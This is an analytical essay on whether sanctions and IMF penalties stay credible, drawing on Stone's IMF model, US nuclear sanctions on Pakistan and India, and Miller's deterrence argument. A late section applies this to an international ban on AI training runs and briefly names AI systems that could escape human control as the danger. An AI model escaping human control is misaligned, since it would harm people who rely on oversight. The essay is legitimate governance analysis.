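Stone's *Lending Credibility*, published two years before the article on Africa, sets out the argument as a game between the IMF, several borrowing governments and private foreign investors. In each round, the investors decide whether to put money into a country. Each government then learns how strongly it is tempted to abandon its promised policy, for example because an election is near, and makes its choice. The other players see the choice but not the temptation. Finally, the IMF pays the next loan instalment or withholds it.

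The Fund gives each country a weight that reflects its importance to the Fund's leading members, and withholding money from a country hurts the Fund more when that country's weight is larger. If the Fund ever fails to carry out a punishment that its own strategy requires, all governments expect it to pay from then on, whatever they do. This loss of reputation corresponds to R, and its size does not depend on which country went unpunished.

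In the resulting equilibrium, the Fund treats borrowers differently according to their importance. Under the harsher regime, which Stone calls "hold the line", a minor country gets no more money until it has met its original target, and that takes at least two consecutive rounds of good behaviour. Under the milder regime, "tit for tat", a more important country has to improve its policy for only one round, and the Fund relaxes the target. Above a second threshold of importance, no threat is credible, and the Fund pays regardless of what the government does.

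Leniency towards a large country does not ruin the Fund's reputation with small ones, as long as everyone knows which countries get different treatment. In Stone's interviews, officials protested that "Bulgaria is not Russia". Stone notes that many models of reputation unnecessarily assume equal treatment, and that a reputation built on unequal treatment is easier to keep.

The model also implies that the Fund will suspend its important borrowers more often than the others. Because a short punishment deters less, an important country breaks its promises more often, and each time the Fund cuts it off briefly. Threatening a long punishment with a low probability would not help, because the Fund would back down whenever it had to carry out the threat. If the Fund could bind itself in advance, everyone would be better off, including the important borrowers, whose promises of sound policy would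 be more believable.

Stone tested the model on monthly data for 26 post-Communist countries in the 1990s. As the model predicts, large countries and those that received a lot of American aid were punished for shorter periods. The Fund suspended Russia's loans repeatedly but never for long, and it often had to scale back its conditions to restart them. Stone had derived the model from Russia's dealings with the Fund between 1992 and 1996, so only the later Russian record and the data from other countries can test it.

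### What 53 African countries show

Africa was a harder test of this view because the United States saw no vital interests there in the 1990s, so political favour should have been scarce. The economist Roland Vaubel had offered a rival explanation, that the IMF itself lacks the will to enforce its loan conditions because lending justifies its budget. If he was right, enforcement should be strictest in the countries that the IMF's rich members watch most closely, whereas it should be weakest there if those members are the ones who interfere.

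Stone used monthly data on 53 countries from 1990 to 2000. The punishment interval here is the time a country spends without access to IMF money. It usually begins when a borrower misses a target and the Fund automatically suspends payments. A survey by IMF researchers found that the Fund interrupted 70 percent of programmes in the 1990s. The interval ends only when the Executive Board, where the leading donors have the most votes, agrees to resume lending, and the board may soften the terms.

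Stone measured a borrower's influence by how much American aid it received and by how closely its votes in the UN General Assembly matched those of the United States or France. He also recorded whether it belonged to the Commonwealth, which links Britain's former colonies, or to the CFA franc zone, a group of African states whose currency France guarantees. The model controlled for the state of the economy, the strength of the government, how soon elections were due and the risk of a coup.

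| Measure of influence | Best estimate of the effect on the punishment interval | Effect with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| American aid, highest against lowest | Under 6 months instead of almost 24 | At least 4.7 months shorter |
| Membership of the CFA franc zone | Almost 17 months shorter | At least 6 months shorter |
| Membership of the Commonwealth | About a year shorter | Between two weeks and two years shorter |
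| UN votes like France's, highest against lowest similarity | Not given | More than 7 months shorter |

How well a country managed its economy explained very little about how long its punishment lasted. A fall in central bank reserves predicted when the Fund would suspend a programme, but not when it would resume it. Short-term government debt was the only economic variable that made a difference, and countries with more of it waited longer for their loans to resume. Stone concludes that the Fund suspends loans for technical reasons but resumes them for political ones.

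The largest figure for American aid needs some caution because the top of the scale is Egypt, which received about $2 billion a year in the early 1990s, while the average country in the data received $32 million. The fourfold difference therefore reflects Egypt, with its special role in Middle Eastern politics, more than the rest of the continent. A one-standard-deviation increase in aid shortened the interval by anywhere from less than one month to 3.5 months.

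British and French aid had no measurable effect, and neither did trade or voting with the United States. Stone had expected the three patrons to behave differently, since France had troops and treaties across Africa and the United States had few commitments there. However, some of his explanations for why aid matters with one patron and votes with another seem devised to fit the results. A country's IMF quota, which reflects the size of its economy, did not matter either. African countries regained IMF funding sooner because of their political ties, not their size, whereas both had helped post-Communist countries.

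Members of the franc zone might have received shorter punishments because they ran better economic policies. Stone replies that better policies would also have kept them in good standing for longer, and finds no such effect in the data.

Only the results for American aid clearly support the prediction that favoured countries lose their loans more often. A country that received no American aid could expect to stay in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt could at the height of its aid. The estimates for countries close to France point the same way, but Stone admits they are too imprecise to be strong evidence. His conclusion nevertheless mentions France alongside the United States. Commonwealth membership made no clear difference. The evidence for frequent but brief suspensions therefore comes from American aid in Africa and the earlier findings from the post-Communist countries.

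### How far an IMF suspension resembles a sanction

Stone introduces his argument with Pakistan. In his account, the IMF cut off Pakistan's access to money when it tested a nuclear weapon and restored it when Pakistan agreed to help the United States against the Taliban in 2001, and neither decision had anything to do with Pakistan's economic management, which remained poor. The record supports his account of the cutoff, but his account of the restoration is too neat, because the United States had already stopped obstructing Pakistan's talks with the IMF in July 1998, when it feared a default. Similarly, Turkey's access to IMF loans seemed assured in the 1990s, while it was helping to contain Iraq, and looked less secure after it refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory.

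A suspension of lending by the Fund works much like a sanction. It takes away something the borrower wants in response to something the borrower did, and the governments that decide when to end it are often the same ones that impose sanctions. When the Fund resumes lending on softer terms after the borrower has failed to meet the original ones, it capitulates in the sense used for sanctions.

The IMF evidence is more useful here because withholding a loan has little effect on the lending governments' trade. A trade sanction hurts the sender's own exporters, so when the sender lifts it, one cannot easily tell whether commerce or strategy was the reason. With IMF loans, T in the inequality is close to zero, so the differences Stone found between countries mostly reflect V.

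Other differences make it risky to apply Stone's numbers to sanctions. A state cannot undo a nuclear test the way a government can repair its budget after overspending. The Fund deals with dozens of borrowers that repeatedly break their promises, so its reputation is at stake every month, while nuclear tests by new states are rare and the value of a reputation for punishing them is harder to judge. The Fund also makes a single decision, whereas each country imposing sanctions can withdraw when it likes. Stone's results are good evidence that political ties shorten penalties, but we cannot use them to estimate how many months shorter a sanction would be.

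### Pakistan from 1979 to 1990

The Symington Amendment of 1976 bars most American aid to any country that traffics in equipment or technology for enriching uranium outside international safeguards, the inspections meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. President Jimmy Carter found Pakistan in violation in 1979 because it was secretly building an enrichment plant.

The cut-off was part of a wider effort. According to declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*, Carter's officials knew that export controls alone could not stop Pakistan's secret purchases. They combined pressure with inducements and asked other governments, including China's, to press Pakistan too. Pakistani officials regarded the bomb as a matter of national survival and claimed an "unfettered right" to nuclear technology.

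After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Pakistan became the main channel for aid to the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The historian Hal Brands quotes the remark in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a set of reviews of new work on nuclear history.

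The United States gave Pakistan aid from 1982 to 1990, which the Arms Control Association notes was possible only because presidents waived the Symington Amendment. The Congressional Research Service puts the combined military and economic aid at about $600 million a year and says that Pakistan exploited its role in the Afghan war to avoid nuclear sanctions.

President Ronald Reagan still sought some limits on Pakistan's nuclear programme. He set them out to the country's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, at the White House on 7 December 1982, and the National Security Archive has published them. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or reprocess spent fuel to extract plutonium without inspections. That month, Secretary of State George Shultz warned Reagan of "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking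 his assurances", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

Pakistan also wanted the most advanced radar for its American F-16 fighters. Senior CIA officials warned that Pakistan would probably share the radar with China. Shultz and others supported the sale anyway, arguing that a refusal would make Pakistan less willing to listen to the United States about nuclear weapons. This is a strange argument for supporters of penalties to accept, since it would justify almost any favour to a country that breaks the rules.

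Later Reagan wrote to Zia asking him not to enrich uranium above five percent, far below what a bomb needs. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, some officials in Washington regarded this limit as a "red line". In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, who directed the American arms control agency, wrote that Zia had "lied to us again" about keeping to the limit, but the aid continued.

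By then Congress had added a second condition. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 banned most economic and military aid to Pakistan unless the president certified every year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would acquire one.

In 1987, Arshad Pervez was arrested for trying to buy nuclear-related material illegally in the United States for Pakistan, and a court later convicted him. The Reagan White House still kept aid flowing to Pakistan for reasons of "national security", the National Security Archive reports. A key figure in Pakistan's procurement network, who had been working with Pervez, left the country just before he could be arrested, and journalists have alleged that State Department officials warned the Pakistanis. *Pakistan* (Brilliant, 1989), a law review article written while the aid was still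 flowing, mainly criticizes the Reagan administration for never using the aid as leverage before approving it. Doing so would have required a willingness to withdraw the aid, which the administration did not have.

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush was unable to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and the Pressler penalties took effect. They lasted longer than the first cut-off, the Symington penalty, which had been in place for about three years before aid resumed. Congress exempted most economic aid from the Pressler penalties in 1995, but the last restrictions remained until the waiver of September 2001, when the United States again needed Pakistan for a war in Afghanistan.

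This sequence matches the last two rows of the invented table, and fatigue does not explain it. But by October 1990 the war was over for the Soviet Union, and Pakistan had moved closer to a usable weapon. The Pressler test was narrow, since a country can enrich uranium well above five percent without possessing a device, so the earlier certifications may have been defensible when presidents signed them. The refusal in 1990 could therefore reflect new facts about the programme as well as a new attitude to Pakistan. Aid also continued for twenty months after the Soviet army left.

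The Symington waivers are better evidence. The amendment's penalty applied to Pakistan's work on uranium enrichment, which nobody in Washington doubted was going on. The United States still waived the penalty for eight years, which is hard to explain except by the war in Afghanistan.

### Whether Washington abandoned its aims

Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, used declassified documents and interviews to argue that American policy towards friendly nuclear states was firmer than it looks. They studied Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, which critics often describe as exceptions to the rule. They write that in each case the United States tried to prevent a bomb despite its other interests. When that failed, it negotiated limits: no tests, no public declaration, no assembled weapons or no transfer of nuclear materials to other states. In Good Authority's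 *Why the Iran deal is a logical extension of U.S. nonproliferation policy*, the same two scholars call such deals a second-best choice, not a surrender. They add that none of the deals was followed by a rush of other countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

The United States reached the first of these understandings with Israel in September 1969. Rajiv's (2015) review of Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* describes an arrangement in which Israel would not advertise its capability by testing and the United States would leave Israel's programme alone. The later deals with South Africa and Pakistan followed the same idea. South Africa did not openly reveal its weapons before deciding to give them up.

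Several historians accept these facts but doubt the conclusion. In the forum by Maddux and Macdonald, Macdonald agrees that Washington went further than people had thought, but suspects that it would have gone further still had the three countries mattered less. For example, it might have sold F-4 fighters to Israel only on the condition that Israel sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer, prefers Rabinowitz's book to the joint article because it shows how much depended on the president. Carter disliked making exceptions, while Richard Nixon and Reagan made bargains more readily. Nuti concludes that strategic priorities "clearly trumped" nonproliferation when the two conflicted.

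Nuti finds similar Soviet behaviour. In the late 1960s India's criticism of the Non-Proliferation Treaty annoyed Moscow, because it might encourage West Germany to stay out. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had signed, and a nuclear India looked like a useful counterweight to China. The Soviet Union did not criticise the test.

The case that geopolitics comes first is strongest in South Asia. Declassified records of American dealings with India and Pakistan support the reading that leaders of both parties put nonproliferation aside whenever it conflicted with another strategic goal. On this reading, they also unintentionally encouraged both nuclear programmes by spreading nuclear technology and adding to the two countries' insecurity and sense of grievance.

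The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rabinowitz and Miller ask whether the United States kept trying to limit Pakistan's programme, and the evidence indicates that it did. The commitment problem concerns whether the penalty lasted, and they do not deny that Pakistan received the aid. Their evidence also fits Stone's model quite well. The IMF lets a favoured borrower resume borrowing on easier targets, and the United States replaced its demand that Pakistan stop enriching uranium with a demand that it keep enrichment below five percent and not conduct a nuclear test. Pakistan then broke the easier enrichment limit too.

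Pakistan kept to the limit on testing until 1998, which is the best evidence that the deals achieved something. But it is doubtful how much the American aid contributed, because Pakistan refrained from testing both during the eight years it received the aid and during the eight years after the aid stopped, and then tested within three weeks of India.

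## The view that the threat deters even if imposed penalties fade

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons despite an American law that threatened heavy penalties, so their case shows only how sanctions work on states already willing to break the rule against proliferation. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014), Nicholas Miller argues that this is the wrong place to judge sanctions, because the threat of American sanctions works mainly on countries that never start a weapons programme. If he is right, penalties can erode quickly in the few cases where senders impose them while the rule still holds almost everywhere else.

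### How the selection effect works

A government considering nuclear weapons has good reason not to pursue them if it relies on the United States for trade, aid or protection and expects Washington to carry out its threat of sanctions. A government with few American ties has little to lose and may go ahead. The United States therefore imposes sanctions mostly on governments that had already decided to accept them, and the sanctions seldom change their minds. Counting only imposed sanctions leaves out the governments that the threat deterred, which makes sanctions look mostly ineffective.

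This is a selection effect, meaning that observable cases differ systematically from unobservable ones. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compares it to speeding fines. Judging a speed limit requires looking at the drivers who slow down as well as the tickets.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose twenty states would each gain 6 units from a bomb. A state starts a programme if that gain exceeds its expected loss from sanctions, which is the chance of sanctions multiplied by the loss they would cause.

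| | 12 dependent states | 8 insulated states |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the bomb | 6 | 6 |
| Loss under sanctions | 10 | 2 |
| Expected cost if the chance of sanctions is 10 percent | 1 | 0.2 |
| Programmes started at that chance | 12 | 8 |
| Expected cost if the chance of sanctions is 90 percent | 9 | 1.8 |
| Programmes started at that chance | 0 | 8 |

Once the threat becomes credible, the number of programmes falls from twenty to eight. The sender imposes sanctions over seven of the eight, and perhaps one target state gives up its programme because the penalty hurts more than it expected. Imposed sanctions then succeed in one case out of seven, although the threat alone stopped twelve of the twenty programmes.

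Erosion still matters in this example, because the loss of 10 units assumes that the penalty lasts its full term. If dependent states expect the sender to relent after they have suffered 60 percent of that loss, their expected loss falls to 5.4 and all twelve start a programme. If they expect to suffer 70 percent, it is 6.3 and none of them does. Real states value the bomb differently, so they would start programmes one by one as the expected penalty shrank, but the threat can still deter if states expect only limited leniency.

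### What Miller measured

Miller tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He measured dependence by combining a country's trade with the United States, the economic and military aid it received, and the American troops on its soil. He then compared the years before and after 1976, when Congress began to write penalties for nuclear programmes into law. Dependence should restrain a country only once it believes the threat, so the link between the two should appear after that date, and in his results it does. His doctoral dissertation (Miller, 2014) concludes that this deterrent effect largely accounts for the decline in new weapons programmes. Nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have in the decades since, according to Brown University's profile of his work, *Nicholas Miller*.

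The comparison over time is the best feature of the design. If countries close to the United States were more peaceful or had more cautious leaders, they should also have held back from seeking a bomb before 1976. But few states have ever sought one, so the result depends on a small number of decisions, and other things changed in the 1970s too.

Miller also listed the cases in which the United States imposed sanctions over nuclear programmes. Once a programme had begun, sanctions succeeded in three of 22 cases, about 14 percent. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea from 2002. Miller expects imposed sanctions to succeed when the target underestimated the sanctions it would face. It may have thought sanctions unlikely, or expected only American sanctions and then faced a broad coalition, as Fuhrmann thinks happened to Iraq and, for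 a time, to Iran.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan both started weapons programmes despite depending heavily on the United States, which seems to contradict Miller. He argues that an American threat was easier to doubt when they started, before the laws of the late 1970s.

Engelhardt (1996) dates South Korea's attempt to acquire nuclear weapons to 1970–1976. President Richard Nixon had announced that allies must take more responsibility for their own defence, and in 1970 the United States began cutting its troops in South Korea from 70,000 to 44,000. Washington later threatened to withdraw military and economic support, and Seoul backed down. Taiwan took longer to persuade. According to embassy cables cited by Miller, its foreign minister reaffirmed in November 1973 that Taiwan would not acquire a reprocessing plant, but American officials were still reporting on its nuclear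 intentions in September 1976 and on a visit by an American nuclear team that December.

Taiwan and South Korea both gave way under heavy American pressure, although each faced a dangerous neighbour. Hersman and Peters add in *Nuclear U-Turns* that Taiwan mostly gave up equipment and facilities, while South Korea mainly changed its intentions. Intentions can change back more easily, which may be one reason South Korea is again the ally that American officials worry about.

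It is less certain how far the threat itself explains the two reversals. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer of the book, points out that Miller judges whether a threat was credible largely by whether the target complied. Taiwan might have believed the early threats and carried on because it feared that the United States would abandon it anyway, or because it thought it could hide the work. Miller accepts that more evidence from inside these governments would help, and attributes the shortage to gaps in declassified records and language barriers.

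Pakistan's 1998 tests are harder to explain on this view. Pakistan went ahead even though it was close to default, depended on foreign lenders and knew that American law required sanctions. One reason is that the United States had already cut off most aid in 1990, so Pakistan had less to lose from new sanctions. India's tests had also given it more reason to respond with its own. Miller's theory is about starting a programme, which Pakistan had done before 1976, and it explains much less about whether a state that already has a weapon will test it.

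In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary examines some of the same history, including South Korea in 1974 to 1976 and Pakistan in 1972 to 1980, but thinks optimism about the American ability to dissuade countries is misplaced. However, he is writing about the technology for making nuclear fuel, which has civilian uses and which allies were unwilling to give up. Miller concedes that the United States failed to persuade its allies to end civilian reprocessing. American threats seem to have worked better against weapons than against the ability to make them.

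### Whether quick forgiveness weakened the next threat

George Bunn, a former American negotiator of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, asked in *The Status of Norms Against Nuclear Testing* (1999) whether the worldwide pause in nuclear testing could survive the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998. It largely did, and over the next quarter century only North Korea tested, beginning in 2006. *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller, 2024) reports that by April 2024 no new country had acquired nuclear weapons for more than 15 years, and none was known to be actively developing them. Iran was the possible exception, but American intelligence agencies judged at the time that it was not building a weapon.

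This good record is weak evidence about the effect of forgiveness, because new programmes had already become rare by 2001. If two began in the 34 years after 1980 and the waiver changed nothing, one would expect one or two more between the final waiver and 2024, with about a one-in-four chance of none. For countries firmly aligned with the United States, Miller counts no new programme since the late 1970s, so two more decades without one cannot show whether the threat got weaker. North Korea's tests do not settle the question either, because it had little American trade or aid to lose.

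Congress rolled back nearly all of the 1998 sanctions on India and Pakistan but left the Glenn Amendment in force (Morrow and Carriere 1999). This is one reason the threat may have survived, since the next country to test a nuclear weapon will face the same automatic penalties unless Congress passes a new waiver.

Hoping for relief is a gamble, as Newell Highsmith, who worked on the 1998 sanctions as a State Department lawyer, explains in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith, 2023). Congress might refuse relief, delay it, or allow only part of it, for instance by permitting spare parts but not modern aircraft. Highsmith adds that India and Pakistan lost foreign investment well after the sanctions ended, although the Asian financial crisis makes that loss hard to attribute. In 1998, however, Congress exempted wheat credit within two months, and it acted before the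 president did. An ally that buys a lot from American firms might reasonably expect similar treatment.

An ally in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would also face penalties sooner than India or Pakistan did, since neither had joined. According to Highsmith, a country that left the treaty and its inspections would lose American government arms sales even if it never built a weapon, and the president could not waive that ban. Other penalties would be weaker than they look, because most allies receive no American aid that could be cut off, and the president could veto UN sanctions and decline to reclaim nuclear material supplied by the United States.

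South Korea is the current test of this view. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, interpret the Washington Declaration of April 2023 as a sign that South Korean restraint is getting harder to secure. In the declaration, the United States promised to consult more closely on nuclear matters and deploy its strategic forces more visibly, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment not to build a bomb. *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025) finds that American efforts to dissuade South Korea have only partly succeeded. It also notes that the United States accommodated Israel and India, so its response to a South Korean bomb is uncertain.

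Miller expects the United States to keep Japan and South Korea non-nuclear because it protects them, but he worries more about Saudi Arabia. If Iran got the bomb, the Saudis might want one too, and the great powers might hesitate to press a country they are all courting. In the Saudi case, he accepts the argument that a threat is hard to believe when the sender needs the target for strategic reasons.

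### Rival explanations

Several other restraints on nuclear weapons appeared at about the same time as the American laws. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s, so a statistical break at 1976 could reflect any of them.

Miller reasonably responds that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the American laws were not. When he included treaty membership in his model, both it and dependence on the United States reduced the odds that a state would seek a bomb. Fuhrmann replies that the treaty may also have made sanctions easier to justify, even against states that had not joined, and the treaty and the laws came too close together to separate their effects.

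Supplier controls are harder to dismiss. Seven countries, including Pakistan, Iraq and Brazil, obtained enrichment or reprocessing technology from America's European allies before 1980. Miller finds no clear case of a European government supplying it afterwards, which he credits partly to American pressure. He asks why export controls would restrain only countries aligned with the United States, when the Soviet Union also belonged to the suppliers' group. This is a fair point, but a country that cannot buy a reprocessing plant may never have to weigh the risk of sanctions. Jayita Sarkar, a historian, doubts that either sanctions or export controls worked well in the 1970s, because firms and governments wanted the sales. She also lists American exceptions, including fuel shipments to India after a 1978 law tightened export rules and silence over a suspected South African test in 1979.

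A third possibility is that security guarantees explain restraint, because a state that trusts an ally to defend it has less need for a bomb. Yet *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017), a dissertation based on American archives, treats Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as exceptions, since each went some way towards nuclear weapons despite a guarantee. Miller's measure of dependence includes American troops, which protect a country but which it could also lose through sanctions, so a link between troops and restraint fits both explanations. South Korea's programme began as the troops were leaving, which fits the protection argument at least as well as the sanctions argument. However, protection alone does not explain why dependence should matter more after 1976 than before.

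Andrew Coe, who reviewed Miller's book, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. Coe argues that if the United States had let its friends build bombs, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same and both would have lost influence, so they colluded to stop everyone. Miller disputes Coe's account of why American policy changed, but the cooperation could still have strengthened the deterrence he describes, because a threat to cut off trade and aid works better if the target has no second patron to turn to. Anderson and colleagues make this point about the present. Iran sold more oil to China in 2022, under American sanctions, than in 2017, when its oil sales were free of them.

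None of these explanations rules out the others, and Miller does not claim that sanctions were the only cause. His evidence makes it likely that the threat mattered for dependent states, but does not show that it would have been enough without treaties, suppliers and a cooperative rival.

### When a target doubts that compliance will help

Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes the opposite problem from erosion, in which the target expects to be penalized even if it complies. A threat persuades only if the target believes that it can avoid the penalty by complying. Otherwise, it may as well build the bomb.

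The condition fits into one inequality. Let G be the gain from breaking the rule and C the loss from sanctions. Let p be the chance of sanctions for a state that breaks the rule, and q the chance for one that keeps it. The state complies if

(p − q) × C > G

In the invented example, a dependent state had G = 6, C = 10, p = 0.9 and q = 0, so the left side was 9 and the state complied. If q rises to 0.4, the left side falls to 5 and the state goes ahead, although the penalty is as severe and as likely as before. Erosion weakens the threat by reducing C, while broken promises of relief do so by raising q.

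Miller gives four examples. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions remained and the United States overthrew its government in 2003. North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years under a 1994 agreement, while the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. North Korea secretly began enriching uranium, and the agreement collapsed. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that brought down Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and restored sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying.

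Libya fits the argument least well, because it got its sanctions relief but the informal assurance about its security failed. Better rules for lifting sanctions will not reassure a government that fears invasion, and Miller's remedies are mostly such rules. He wants presidents to involve Congress in nuclear deals so that the next administration is less likely to abandon them. He also wants faster relief, helped by government export credits, and a willingness to lift some sanctions imposed for other reasons. He does not discuss the risk that a president could use the power to reward compliance promptly to excuse a useful partner that has not complied.

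Erosion and unreliable relief affect different countries. India and Pakistan got relief without meeting the main demands, because American farmers, firms and generals wanted something from them. Iraq and Iran had few friends in Washington to argue for relief even when they complied. A friendly state may therefore expect a penalty too short to deter it, while a hostile state expects one that compliance will not end. In 2024 Miller warned that Iran might try to build a bomb, believing that the United States and Israel would not go to war to stop it. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and was at war with Iran in 2026, so it was no longer relying on sanctions alone.

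### What the argument would need in the case of AI

Miller's argument would apply to an AI red line only if the states able to cross it depended on the states enforcing it. The United States was the dominant sender of nuclear sanctions, and many of the countries that might have built a bomb relied on it. But the United States is among the most likely violators of a ban on certain training runs. The nuclear record doesn't show how other states would deter the United States, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits American weapons. The threat of sanctions would work best on middle-sized countries that rely on American, European or Chinese suppliers and might otherwise host a forbidden run.

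The breach also has to be visible. Seismic stations can detect an underground explosion, but from outside, a training run looks much like any other heavy use of a data centre. Civilian nuclear power suggests a partial solution. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes involve foreign purchases, identifiable scientists and inspected sites, which help intelligence agencies detect secret work, and they give a state more to lose from sanctions. An AI industry that buys its equipment abroad might likewise be easier to monitor and more vulnerable to sanctions. States could also impose the penalty for an earlier, more visible step, such as expelling inspectors, as American law does for countries that leave nuclear safeguards.

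Finally, governments would have to fear the penalty before they commit to the run. South Korea and Taiwan started before the American laws existed, and the United States needed years of pressure to stop them. If states agree on a compute threshold only after several developers are close to it, they will be trying to halt programmes already under way. American nuclear sanctions worked in that situation three times out of 22.

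Even a successful threat might not be enough. In the invented example, it stopped twelve programmes and left eight. The world has lived with nine nuclear powers because a ninth arsenal adds to the danger without necessarily causing a catastrophe. But if the red line forbids a system that could escape human control, a single insulated state that ignores the threat could do the damage the rule was meant to prevent.

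## The view that a sanction's rules decide how long it lasts

The Glenn Amendment obliged President Clinton to punish India for its 1998 tests and gave him no legal way to lift the penalties. Seventeen months later, Brownback II let the president end all of them on his own authority. India still had its weapons and had not signed the test ban, so its conduct does not explain the change. Attia and Grauvogel (2019), in *Easier In Than Out*, argue that the choices senders make when they write a sanction shape how it ends years later. On this view, a government may have to keep a penalty it no longer wants because it cannot win the vote to end it, or may lose one it still wants because a partner will not renew it.

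### What each clause does

A government can most easily excuse a useful country before any penalty exists, because it only has to do nothing. The Glenn Amendment removed that option by making sanctions automatic, apart from a 30-day delay, but it did not prevent later exemptions. The automatic start may even have hastened the first one. Nobody had chosen the penalties with Pakistan in mind, so they cut off farm credit weeks before a large wheat tender. A government picking its own measures would probably have left farm credit alone. Discretionary sanctions should also last longer on average because senders impose them only where they are willing to accept the harm to their own interests.

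The African Union has a standing policy of suspending a member after a coup until constitutional order returns. Its sanctions on Mauritania (2005–2007), Guinea (2008–2010) and Niger (2010–2011) ended within about two years, once politicians had agreed on a return to civilian rule.

How long a sanction with a waiver lasts depends largely on what the law requires the president to find. The Pressler Amendment required the president to certify every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, a claim that intelligence agencies could contradict. Brownback II required him to certify that keeping the military and export penalties would not serve American national security. A president who wants an ally can nearly always reach that judgement, so the penalty depends on the target's strategic value more than on its breach. The Pressler test did stop aid in 1990, although the United States also needed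 Pakistan less by then.

An expiry date forces the sender to decide again whether to keep a sanction. Attia and Grauvogel found expiry dates in only 5 percent of American sanctions decisions and review provisions in about 10 percent. The European Union's arms embargo on China, which dates from 1989, has neither. It has practically no effect on European arms sales to China, yet it remains in place, partly because nothing obliges the member states to reconsider it. An expiry date would have ended it, but expiry dates also give every reluctant partner a regular opportunity to end a sanction that still works, so their effect on duration depends on who has to agree to the renewal.

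When a sanction has stated conditions for lifting, the target knows what would end the penalty and the senders know when to stop. More than a third of American sanctions documents set no clear objective. Vague aims also make it easier for senders to diverge. During the nuclear talks with Iran before 2015, the European Union eased its sanctions as the negotiations advanced, while Republicans in Congress thought that Iran had conceded too little. In *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Sabatini and Isard (2025) advise governments to announce a limited goal at the start and to plan for both escalation and easing. They think that poor early planning too often leaves sanctions "inflexibly locked in place". They are worried about penalties that last too long. A clear condition can shorten a sanction by making it easier for the target to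 comply, which would count as success rather than erosion.

Monitoring can shorten or prolong a sanction. A sanctions committee or panel of experts shows commitment, which may persuade the target to give way early. Senders also learn from regular reports when a measure is failing. However, a government that has put money and prestige into monitoring may be reluctant to admit that the sanction failed. The UN and regional organisations set up monitoring bodies far more often than the United States or the European Union.

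### What the data on ended sanctions show

Attia and Grauvogel's *International Sanctions Termination Dataset* covers 399 sanctions that the United States, the European Union, the UN and regional organisations had in force at some time between 1990 and 2018. Each sender's sanctions count separately, so three senders sanctioning one country make three cases. Attia and colleagues report that senders had lifted more than 74 percent of the sanctions by 2018, and that less than a third of cases ended with the target complying in full, so senders lifted more than 160 sanctions without full compliance. In an earlier version of the data, with 292 cases, the share lifted was about 85 percent, so the figure depends a good deal on which cases are included.

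Sanctions tend to last longer in these data if they have a monitoring body or if their goals changed along the way, and they tend to be shorter if they have clear conditions for lifting. In the earlier version, American sanctions lasted eight years on average, UN sanctions seven, European ones six and those of regional organisations five. The American average fits the view that vague, open-ended rules prolong a sanction, but most UN sanctions have review provisions and clear requirements for relief and still last almost as long. A likelier reason for the length of UN sanctions is that most respond to armed conflicts, while many European and regional ones respond to coups, which usually take less time to resolve.

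The same difficulty affects the link between monitoring and duration. Suppose senders impose 100 sanctions in easy disputes, which always last two years, and 100 in hard disputes, which always last ten. They monitor 20 of the easy cases and 80 of the hard ones, and monitoring has no effect on duration. The monitored sanctions will average 8.4 years and the others 3.6. An analyst who could not tell easy disputes from hard ones would conclude that monitoring makes sanctions last more than twice as long.

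Changed goals present a different problem, because they become more likely the longer a sanction lasts. A sanction that ends after six months has had little time to acquire a new purpose, while one that lasts twenty years will often outlive the dispute that started it. Long duration may therefore lead to changed goals, which may do nothing to prolong the sanction.

Political circumstances also influence when sanctions end, whatever their rules. Attia and colleagues identified causes of compliance and capitulation that are not part of a sanction's design, such as the target's economy, its political alignment with the sender and a new leader in the sender country. In his first months as president, for example, Barack Obama lifted sanctions on 44 countries that had refused to exempt Americans from the International Criminal Court. George W. Bush had kept these sanctions for more than six years.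 If each of the 44 is a separate case, one election led to the end of over a quarter of the 150 American cases in the earlier version.

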